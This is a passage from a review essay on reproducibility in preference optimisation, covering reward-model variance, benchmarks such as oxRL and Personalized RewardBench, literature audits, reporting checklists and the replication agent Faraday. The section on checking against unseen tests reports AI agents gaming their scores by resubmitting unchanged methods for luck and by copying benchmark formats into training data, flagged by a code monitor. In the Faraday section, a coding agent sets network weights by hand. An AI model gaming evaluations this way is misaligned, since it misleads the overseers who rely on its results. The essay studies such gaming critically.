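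Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the lower limit on training time. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

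To test the theory, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. They put all the rewards on a common scale and varied the data behind the reward models. These are five of the seven rewards they compared:

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
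| Reward model trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Reward model trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward with the gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The last reward ranked every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. One learned reward model worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes over the data. Accuracy mattered more later, when the gains from learned reward models levelled off and could reverse.

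Across the six rewards other than the true one, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, and they note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. A developer might offset low variance with a higher learning rate, so it probably does most harm in comparisons that give every reward model the same settings.

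Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several starting models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between starting models, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every starting model. This could also partly explain the effect of lineage in the PPO experiments.

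*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a measure of accuracy that gives less weight to ranking mistakes that do little harm during training. This measure usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them could still be weak.

### Personalized RewardBench

RewardBench treats one answer as better for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead has 2,830 pairs of answers built around what a particular user wanted. The questions and lists of users' requirements came from an existing dataset, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.9% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

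That figure is hard to interpret because the main test gives the reward model no information about the user, such as whether they want the historical background. Any accuracy above 50% therefore has to come from qualities that make the preferred answer look better in general. Raters did see such a difference, scoring the preferred answers in the society and culture section 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a lack of training on that kind of input.

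They also claim that the benchmark predicts results after best-of-N and PPO much better than two earlier personalised benchmarks do. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for the others. But each correlation is calculated from only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance, and swapping two reward models in one ranking can change it by 0.17. Ma and colleagues answer that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes the individual accuracies precise but does not make up for the small number of reward models.

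### Testbeds for training algorithms

Most comparisons of algorithms share a dataset and little else. Three datasets recur in the experiments on DPO and PPO: the Reddit summaries known as TL;DR, Anthropic's HH, and UltraFeedback. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) went further and simulated the people who provide the preferences. In 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* offered its oxRL framework as a standard benchmark for training algorithms, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* released its scores as a table that others can search. They control very different amounts of the process:

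| Testbed | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR and HH | Prompts, answers and human choices | Starting model, reward model, algorithm, tuning, judge |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts, answers and GPT-4's scores | The same, and many teams also replace the answers |
| AlpacaFarm | Prompts, simulated annotators, number of labels, evaluation | Algorithm and tuning |
| oxRL | Qwen 2.5 models, training data, gradient method, learning rate, code, tests | Loss, its own hyperparameters, computing time |
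| Table of DPO runs | Models, data, loss, settings tried, scores | The rule for choosing a setting |

A shared dataset has not been enough to settle disputes. Ahmadian et al. and Xu et al. both used HH but reached opposite conclusions about DPO and PPO. Two papers that name UltraFeedback may even have trained on entirely different answers, because some teams keep only its prompts, as in SimPO's Instruct settings.

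AlpacaFarm made the source of the preferences repeatable. It pools 13 simulated annotators, made by varying the language model and its instructions, and flips some of their choices at random to imitate the disagreement among real annotators. A model trained too hard against a reward model fitted to human choices eventually gets worse, and *AlpacaFarm* reports that the simulation captured both this decline and the relative performance of different methods. But the simulated preferences still come from language models, so a method that fits those preferences gains an advantage that it might not have with people. Razin and colleagues later took their SFT data from AlpacaFarm but used ArmoRM in place of its annotators.

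### oxRL and the table of DPO runs

oxRL comes closest to a true benchmark for algorithms. To enter a new method, a researcher writes its loss function, and the framework supplies the model loading, data, training loop and evaluation. Li also released the configuration files, the raw outputs and a prescribed statistical test, and compares the project to GLUE and HELM, two well-known benchmarks for finished models.

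oxRL's fixed settings give every method the same conditions, but the comparison isn't necessarily fair. Every main method uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits some losses better than others, while the method's own hyperparameters remain open to choice. One unsuitable value can do a lot of damage, as SimPO's beta of 0.1 did. Training is also short. Each of three passes covers 400 small batches, and the configuration combines eight batches into one update, which works out at about 150 updates in all, compared with the 2,031 that Mahadik and colleagues made on their main dataset. A method that learns slowly but ends up better would lose under oxRL's rules. The framework doesn't equalise computing time either, and the best reinforcement learning method at 1.5 billion parameters took about six times as long as SFT.

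There is little sign so far that outside groups have adopted oxRL. In June 2026, the latest version listed on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, was still 1.7.2, released on 4 March, before the paper (*recent updates for oxrl*, 2026). That version may not include Li's correction to the random seeds. Mahadik and colleagues, whose study appeared seven months after Li's, trained their models with a different library, TRL, and do not cite oxRL.

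The table of DPO runs records the settings, training time and scores on eleven benchmarks for each checkpoint. Researchers can use it to check, for example, whether it is safe to drop the worst half of the settings after 400 updates. This check takes a few lines of code, whereas the original runs took 8,454 GPU-hours to train and 3,395 to evaluate.

Mahadik and colleagues left the trained models out of the release because of their size, so nobody can use the table to try a new judge, add a benchmark or inspect the answers. The table covers only DPO, with one seed per setting, so a search rule could appear to work because it fits chance variation in those runs. The table dates from October 2026, and other groups have had little time to use it. RewardBench 2 spread faster, perhaps because testing a reward model takes much less compute than training a language model. *R-Align* is one of the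 outside papers that report scores on it.

### Methods that win only on the benchmark

Even if everyone agreed on one training benchmark, the method that did best on it might not do best anywhere else. ORPO's imitation term, for example, may have helped it on Li's school mathematics problems but held it back in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments. Researchers might have kept that term if they had standardised on the mathematics problems and dropped it if they had standardised on chat. In either case, they could have reproduced their result with many seeds without discovering that it depended on the task.

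The more researchers reuse a benchmark, the more they favour methods that happen to suit it. This may have happened with RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on its two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suggest that other developers had fitted their models to the first version. The agreement could also be weaker because other developers' models differ more in design and training data.

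Overlap between training and test data does not always raise scores. RewardBench's maintainers warned Skywork's developers that about 5,000 of the training prompts for their reward models might overlap with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that scores rose when the team retrained on cleaned data, so the overlap was probably not the reason for the models' success. It adds that many other reward models on the leaderboard had used the same kind of data.

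A statistical test does not fully protect a benchmark from false positives if the benchmark stays open to new entries. Li's significance threshold of 0.0026 corrects for 19 comparisons with DPO. If 100 more methods were submitted, all exactly as good as DPO, there would be about a 23% chance (1 − 0.9974¹⁰⁰) that at least one would appear significantly better or worse than DPO, assuming independent tests.

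### Checking on unseen tests

One remedy is to let researchers optimise for some benchmarks and judge their methods on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this with AI agents. This was a demanding test because agents can try far more methods than a human team. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Preference optimisation was among their tools, and 95% of the methods they proposed for power seeking used it, mostly as DPO.

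For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier results, chose a method and wrote a description of it before seeing any score.
2. A separate monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model.
3. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. An evaluator tested the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if general ability had clearly fallen.
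5. The agents saw the scores and tried again.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a safety score from 0.6 to 0.8, when 1 is perfect, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method could not win by improving on only one benchmark. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.4, but shares of 0.8 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0.

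Each problem had a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour. The methods did better than the untrained models for almost every problem and conversation length, on both the original and the larger models. However, when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

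The Petri results are the cleanest evidence, because Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and with Petri. They picked the method that scored best on it, so they describe the benchmark as a validation set for these later tests.

Their records also show how researchers can exploit a benchmark without seeing its questions. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored well by luck, reached the top three for its problem. A person who reruns a method until it scores well gets the same benefit and usually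 leaves no record for a monitor.

This is good evidence that optimising several varied benchmarks can produce real improvements. It is weaker evidence that a benchmark can rank algorithms correctly, because the main comparison was with an untrained model, and a method can beat that model on every unseen test but still be worse than its closest rival. In two extra experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an LLM judge considered novel. The winning novel methods matched or beat the ordinary winners on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. When tested with Petri, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy, so the benchmark ranking did not reliably carry over.

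A test also stops being unseen once someone optimises against it. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues used Petri to score more than 50 attempts. The best reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%, with only about 2,400 training examples. Because the search was guided by Petri scores this time, the 65% needs to be confirmed on a test that wasn't used in the search.

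## Audits of the literature and proposed reporting standards

A benchmark score omits how many settings a team tried and how many runs it discarded, so readers can learn this only from the paper, its code or another team that repeats the work. Audits suggest that machine learning papers share far more code and data than they did ten years ago, but there is much less evidence that anyone checks alignment results independently.

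### Ten papers and one coder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for five markers of good practice. Four of the papers were about RLHF, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one met the marker for complete reporting, while nine discussed their limitations substantively.

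Ten papers are very few. When no paper in a sample of n has some feature, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For ten papers the upper limit is 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers having independent checks. For the four RLHF papers alone, the limit is 49%. If thirty papers had no checks, the limit would still be 11%.

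The interval also assumes a random sample and correct coding. Navaie, who was also proposing a remedy, coded all ten papers alone, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. Navaie treats the figures as indicative and has registered a larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

The marker for independent checks is flawed because a paper normally appears before outsiders have had a chance to repeat its main experiment, so it can rarely cite a replication of itself. Huang and colleagues, for example, reproduced OpenAI's summarisation results about four years after OpenAI published them. Including more papers in the audit would not fix this, but following each paper for several years and looking for later attempts to repeat it would give a fairer picture.

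### Larger audits of machine learning

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The audit also covered pseudocode, data splits, hardware, software versions and experimental set-up. The share of papers that documented at least five of these seven items rose from 8% to 43%.

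Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not try to reproduce any. They took success rates from a study by Gundersen and colleagues, who had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with data only (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, which gives

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

The estimate for thousands of papers therefore rests on 22 of them. For 6 successes out of 7, the 95% interval is about 49% to 97%, and Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The increase in sharing is much better established, although the language model only checked whether a paper mentioned a link to code, not whether the code worked.

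Raff tested reproducibility more directly by trying to reimplement 255 papers without the authors' code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63.5% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, in which case the gap exaggerates the effect of their help.

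None of this reveals much about preference optimisation in particular, where the usual problem is an unfair comparison. A paper could document all seven items that Coakley and colleagues counted and still compare a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned DPO baseline.

### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. Several items are directly relevant to the failures in this field. Authors had to indicate whether they reported the range of hyperparameters they considered, how they selected the best configuration, the exact number of evaluation runs, and the average and variation of their results. The conference also encouraged authors to release code for accepted papers and invited volunteers to reproduce those papers.

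The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, which is hard to believe when 89% said they described how they ran experiments. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues, who helped run the programme, acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that it improved the quality of papers.

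Coakley and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing how fast each of their seven items improved before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 cases, about what chance would produce (p = 0.84). The exception was hardware reporting, which grew faster afterward at all five conferences, by far the most at NeurIPS.

This is weak evidence against checklists. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and ICLR had introduced only an optional statement. Items that most papers already had, such as open data, also had little room to improve faster. At NeurIPS alone, five of the seven items improved faster afterwards. Documentation of the experimental set-up there had been falling by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 3.1 points a year. This result could be chance, and other changes in those years may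 have contributed.

Later versions of the checklist are more specific, but still leave authors a lot of freedom. Under the text reproduced in *Affective AI Safety* (2026), authors should give the exact command and environment needed to reproduce the results, but a paper cannot be rejected just for omitting code unless the code is central to its contribution. The copy in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also requires every submission to provide some reasonable way to reproduce its results, with or without code.

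### Navaie's eight principles

Navaie proposes a stricter code for alignment research, on the grounds that a false claim of safety can do much more damage than a false claim of accuracy. Its eight principles cover:

1. transparency, including plans registered before the experiment;
2. full reporting of failures, funding and conflicts of interest;
3. claims no stronger than the evidence;
4. independent verification;
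5. lasting, versioned storage of data, code and models;
6. organised attempts to break the result;
7. a structured record of what remains uncertain;
8. "epistemic hygiene", such as labelling conjecture clearly, which the scoring rubric replaces with relevance to decisions.

A reviewer scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial, and 2 if the paper meets a stated threshold. For independent verification, strong checks by the original team earn 1. A score of 2 requires a replication by a separate team, structured outside red-teaming, or a package designed for hostile replication that has either a clear protocol or evidence that others have used it.

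Navaie tested the rubric on eight well-known papers, four of them on RLHF. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and 0 for the record of uncertainty. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed on about 20 of the 24 scores, so other people can probably apply the rubric, but nobody has tested whether papers with high scores replicate better. Huang and colleagues later reproduced one of the eight, OpenAI's summarisation paper, but this could not raise its score because coders may consider only the paper and materials linked by its authors.

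The code sets stricter requirements for work with higher stakes. Exploratory work need only label its conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple record of uncertainty. Empirical claims that steer research need an analysis plan, full reporting and a replication package. Only claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, or that justify deploying a system, need independent replication or adversarial testing. A paper claiming that a new loss beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 would normally fall in the middle group, so even this demanding code would not require anyone else to check the result.

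### Simpler objectives and open models

Over a decade, researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave when someone deliberately manipulates their input, proposed many defences for image classifiers and other models. Later evaluations broke most of them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and argue that work on language models risks repeating the pattern.

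They want researchers to measure one type of harm at a time, because a single score that mixes toxicity, fairness and copyright also reflects different developers' choices about what a model should do. They want academics to favour testing open models, which others can retest, over setting records against proprietary ones. They also recommend shared leaderboards and warn that proprietary judges may change over time.

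Preference optimisation already meets part of this standard, since most of its published comparisons use open models, but its reliance on closed judges is the bigger weakness. Simpler objectives are harder to adopt without losing something. School mathematics is easy to mark, but Li's ranking of SimPO and DPO still depended on the rule for answer format, and the ranking may not hold for chat. Schwinn and colleagues present simple sub-problems as a complement to broader evaluation, which seems right. They argue from history and have not tested their proposals experimentally, but they plan to revisit the argument after a year or more.

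### Matching causes to disclosures

Readers could see most of the known causes of false or fragile results if authors disclosed the right details. The table compares the 2019 NeurIPS checklist, Navaie's code and the checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) reproduces and analyses the ACL checklist. "Partly" means that a standard covers some of the detail or covers it only in general terms.

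| Cause | Disclosure that would expose it | NeurIPS 2019 | ACL | Navaie's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning budgets | Ranges and number of settings tried for every method, including baselines | Partly: ranges and selection method | Partly: search and best values | Partly: baselines and experimental detail |
| Too few seeds | Number of training runs per method and the score of each | Partly: evaluation runs and variation | Partly: single run, mean or maximum | No |
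| Tokenizer or template fault | Versions of both, with the token numbers of a sample prompt | Partly: code and dependencies | Partly: package versions | Partly: software environment |
| Different data version | Dataset version or file hash, filters and source of labels | Partly: link, exclusions and preprocessing | Partly: size and splits | Yes: versioned release with a permanent identifier |
| Different judge version | Dated judge model, prompt, settings and saved verdicts | Partly: definition of the measure | Partly: models and settings | Partly: evaluation pipeline |
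| Selection of the best run | Number of runs, selection rule and results of the rejected runs | Partly: selection method | Partly: whether the score is a maximum | Yes: failures reported and main outcome fixed in advance |

The first row matters most here, and none of the three standards explicitly calls for equal detail on the baselines. Meng and colleagues went further than many researchers by publishing search ranges for every method in the SimPO paper, so readers can see that SimPO had the larger search. Readers cannot determine from the ranges whether the extra tuning caused SimPO's lead, but a sceptic can use them to decide what to test.

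Accurate disclosure can also mislead. Li's three identical DPO runs, labelled with different seeds, would have satisfied a reporting item on runs and variation. A file hash for each trained model would have exposed the fault immediately, because the hashes would have matched.

### Cost

Reporting settings and completed runs costs very little, but extra runs can be expensive. An online copy of the NeurIPS instructions, *paper information checklist*, lists excessive computing cost as an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. This is reasonable for a very large model but less convincing for the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in most DPO papers. At about six hours per run and $3 per GPU-hour, as in Li's study, five runs each of DPO and one rival would cost about $180. Those runs can be enough to show that a lead came from one lucky seed.

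Tuning every baseline properly takes far more compute, as it did for Gorbatovski and colleagues. Navaie worries that strict rules could shut out groups without much computing power, and suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Researchers who can't tune every baseline can instead narrow their claims, for example by stating in the abstract that they tested only one setting for DPO.

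### Closed models, trade secrets and dangerous details

Some authors cannot release all their data and code. When NeurIPS introduced its code policy, Pineau and colleagues heard objections about confidential data and proprietary software, and suggested that authors with private data add results on a public dataset. Many industry authors did release code, though often only after acceptance. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in documentation between industry-affiliated and purely academic papers over the decade they studied. But they could examine only the papers that companies chose to publish, and companies may not submit their most valuable methods to conferences.

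*Position* (2026), which argues for strengthening verifiability where nobody can enforce reproducibility, identifies unreleased code and data as the more prominent obstacle. It describes four measures at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*: checklists, structured abstracts, badges for open materials, and published reports of attempts to reproduce its papers. A company that keeps its weights secret could still adopt part of this approach by releasing the evaluation answers and the judge's verdicts. Outsiders could then rescore the answers and check the statistics, though they could not check the training.

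Navaie offers a comparison with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects without publishing how to make the drug. The code has four disclosure levels:

| Level | Release |
|---|---|
| L0 | Everything public, as far as the law allows |
| L1 | Public, with sensitive prompts, weights or attack details removed |
| L2 | Sensitive material shared only with vetted replicators or red-teamers |
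| L3 | Existence and reason for the restriction published now, material released later |

For dangerous material, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would record who could misuse it, how much harm could follow, what safeguards are feasible, which level applies and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log, and outsiders could appeal. This would stop authors from citing danger without explanation, although it would add a lot of work for a small research group.

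Most of the details missing from preference optimisation papers would be safe to publish. A dataset of harmful requests may need restricted access, but the DPO baseline's learning rate and the number of seeds do not. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason for omitting these details when the paper already includes the new loss function.

### Checklists that authors complete without thinking

Some authors put little effort into the ACL checklist. Jinnath and Zhao examined the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing. When authors in the main track answered "no" to a question that needed an explanation, about 45% of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. About 6% of all checklists contained contradictions. Word count is a crude measure, since "we ran each model once" is short but clear. The questions on experiments had the lowest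 rate of poor explanations.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to every item fell below this trend. Reviewers may have noticed that some of these answers were careless. The trend does not show that the checklist made papers better, because careful researchers may both write better papers and have more to report.

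Pineau and colleagues cite a review which found that CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete. More complete reports are the realistic goal for checklists in machine learning too, because a checklist cannot ensure that baselines are strong.

To counter box-ticking, Navaie proposes checking authors' checklist answers. Conferences would audit randomly chosen papers after acceptance, and a lottery would select some safety claims for independent verification. Authors would publish hashes of their files so that any replacement before an audit could be detected. One wrong token or unused seed can alter a result in this field, so even a small random audit would probably find more problems than another page of checklist questions. No conference has yet tested the full scheme.

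### Why few researchers replicate

Replication benefits everyone, but researchers get little credit for doing it. Pineau and colleagues note that publishing a new positive result takes less evidence than overturning an old one, which may require several teams. Volunteers in the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility challenge signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 reports went through review. Many volunteers were students whose professors had made the challenge a course project.

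The incentives also work against careful authors. A team that tunes DPO as thoroughly as its own method will usually report a smaller gain than a team that does not, and may fare worse at review. Navaie describes a similar problem for companies, in which one that accepts hostile replication bears the cost and delay while its rivals do not. If a conference set the same requirement for every submission, careful authors would no longer be at a disadvantage there. Navaie would also use research grants and government purchasing rules for this purpose.

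These incentives may explain why so many replications in preference optimisation appear in papers with another purpose. Teams rerun DPO as a baseline for a new method, so they have a reason to accept a low DPO score. Large neutral comparisons are more trustworthy, but they take months of computing and appear long after a method has become widely used.

### Faraday

AI agents could change this by making replication cheap. In August 2026 the company Inherent introduced Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to replicate research (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). Faraday plans the experiments and directs a larger coding agent, GPT-5.5, to write most of the code.

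One benchmark drew 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science. In each task, an agent received a paper with one results figure removed and had an hour, with a seventh of a GPU, to recreate the figure from its own experiments. When the full experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller one. An LLM judge scored how closely the figure matched the original, how well the results supported the paper's claim, how faithfully the agent implemented the experiment, how well it used the available compute and how honestly it behaved.

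Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. The 60% is the better guide, because Faraday had trained on the machine learning tasks. Some of its best work followed good scientific practice. When replicating a figure on how well models predict the forces between atoms, it repeated the training five times at each dataset size and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt used one seed. In another task, when a small network failed to learn a rhythm and the coding agent started setting the weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked.

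The quality of these replications is hard to assess in absolute terms because even experts disagreed about them. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge had disagreed, the rank correlation was only 0.30 between two human experts and 0.19 between the judge and the experts. Four sets of original authors gave mixed reviews. One praised the "nice and clever toy task design", while another comment was that the chosen problem was probably too easy.

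Faraday also failed on several papers whose results Falck and colleagues believe to be sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence against the original research. Suppose 70 of 100 published claims are true, and an agent fails to replicate 40% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. It would fail on 28 true claims and 27 false ones, so only about half of the claims it failed to replicate would be false. Nobody has measured these rates for Faraday.

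A successful replication by Faraday also needs careful interpretation. Two of the judge's five criteria reward agreement with the original paper, so training may have taught Faraday to look for a version of the experiment that works. This is useful for recovering missing details but risky for testing a doubtful claim. An agent meant to test claims would need some training tasks where the correct answer is that there is no effect.

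Preference optimisation would be hard for the current version of Faraday. All the agents did worst on papers about language models, and worse on recent papers than on older ones. An hour on a seventh of a GPU is far too little to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, and the methods may rank differently on a smaller model. Falck and colleagues also tried eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Faraday beat Claude on five of them, but these results come from one attempt each, and no human checked the scores.

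Agents could still make some replication routine quite soon. It takes more patience than scientific judgement to rerun released code with new seeds, try as many settings for DPO as for its rival, or count the tokens at the start of a prompt. Better models should help, since Faraday's scores rose when a stronger coding model replaced the one it had trained with. A conference could have agents run these checks on every accepted paper with code and send any discrepancy to its authors before publication. Someone would have to pay for the GPUs, and people would still have to decide whether a discrepancy undermines the paper's claim.
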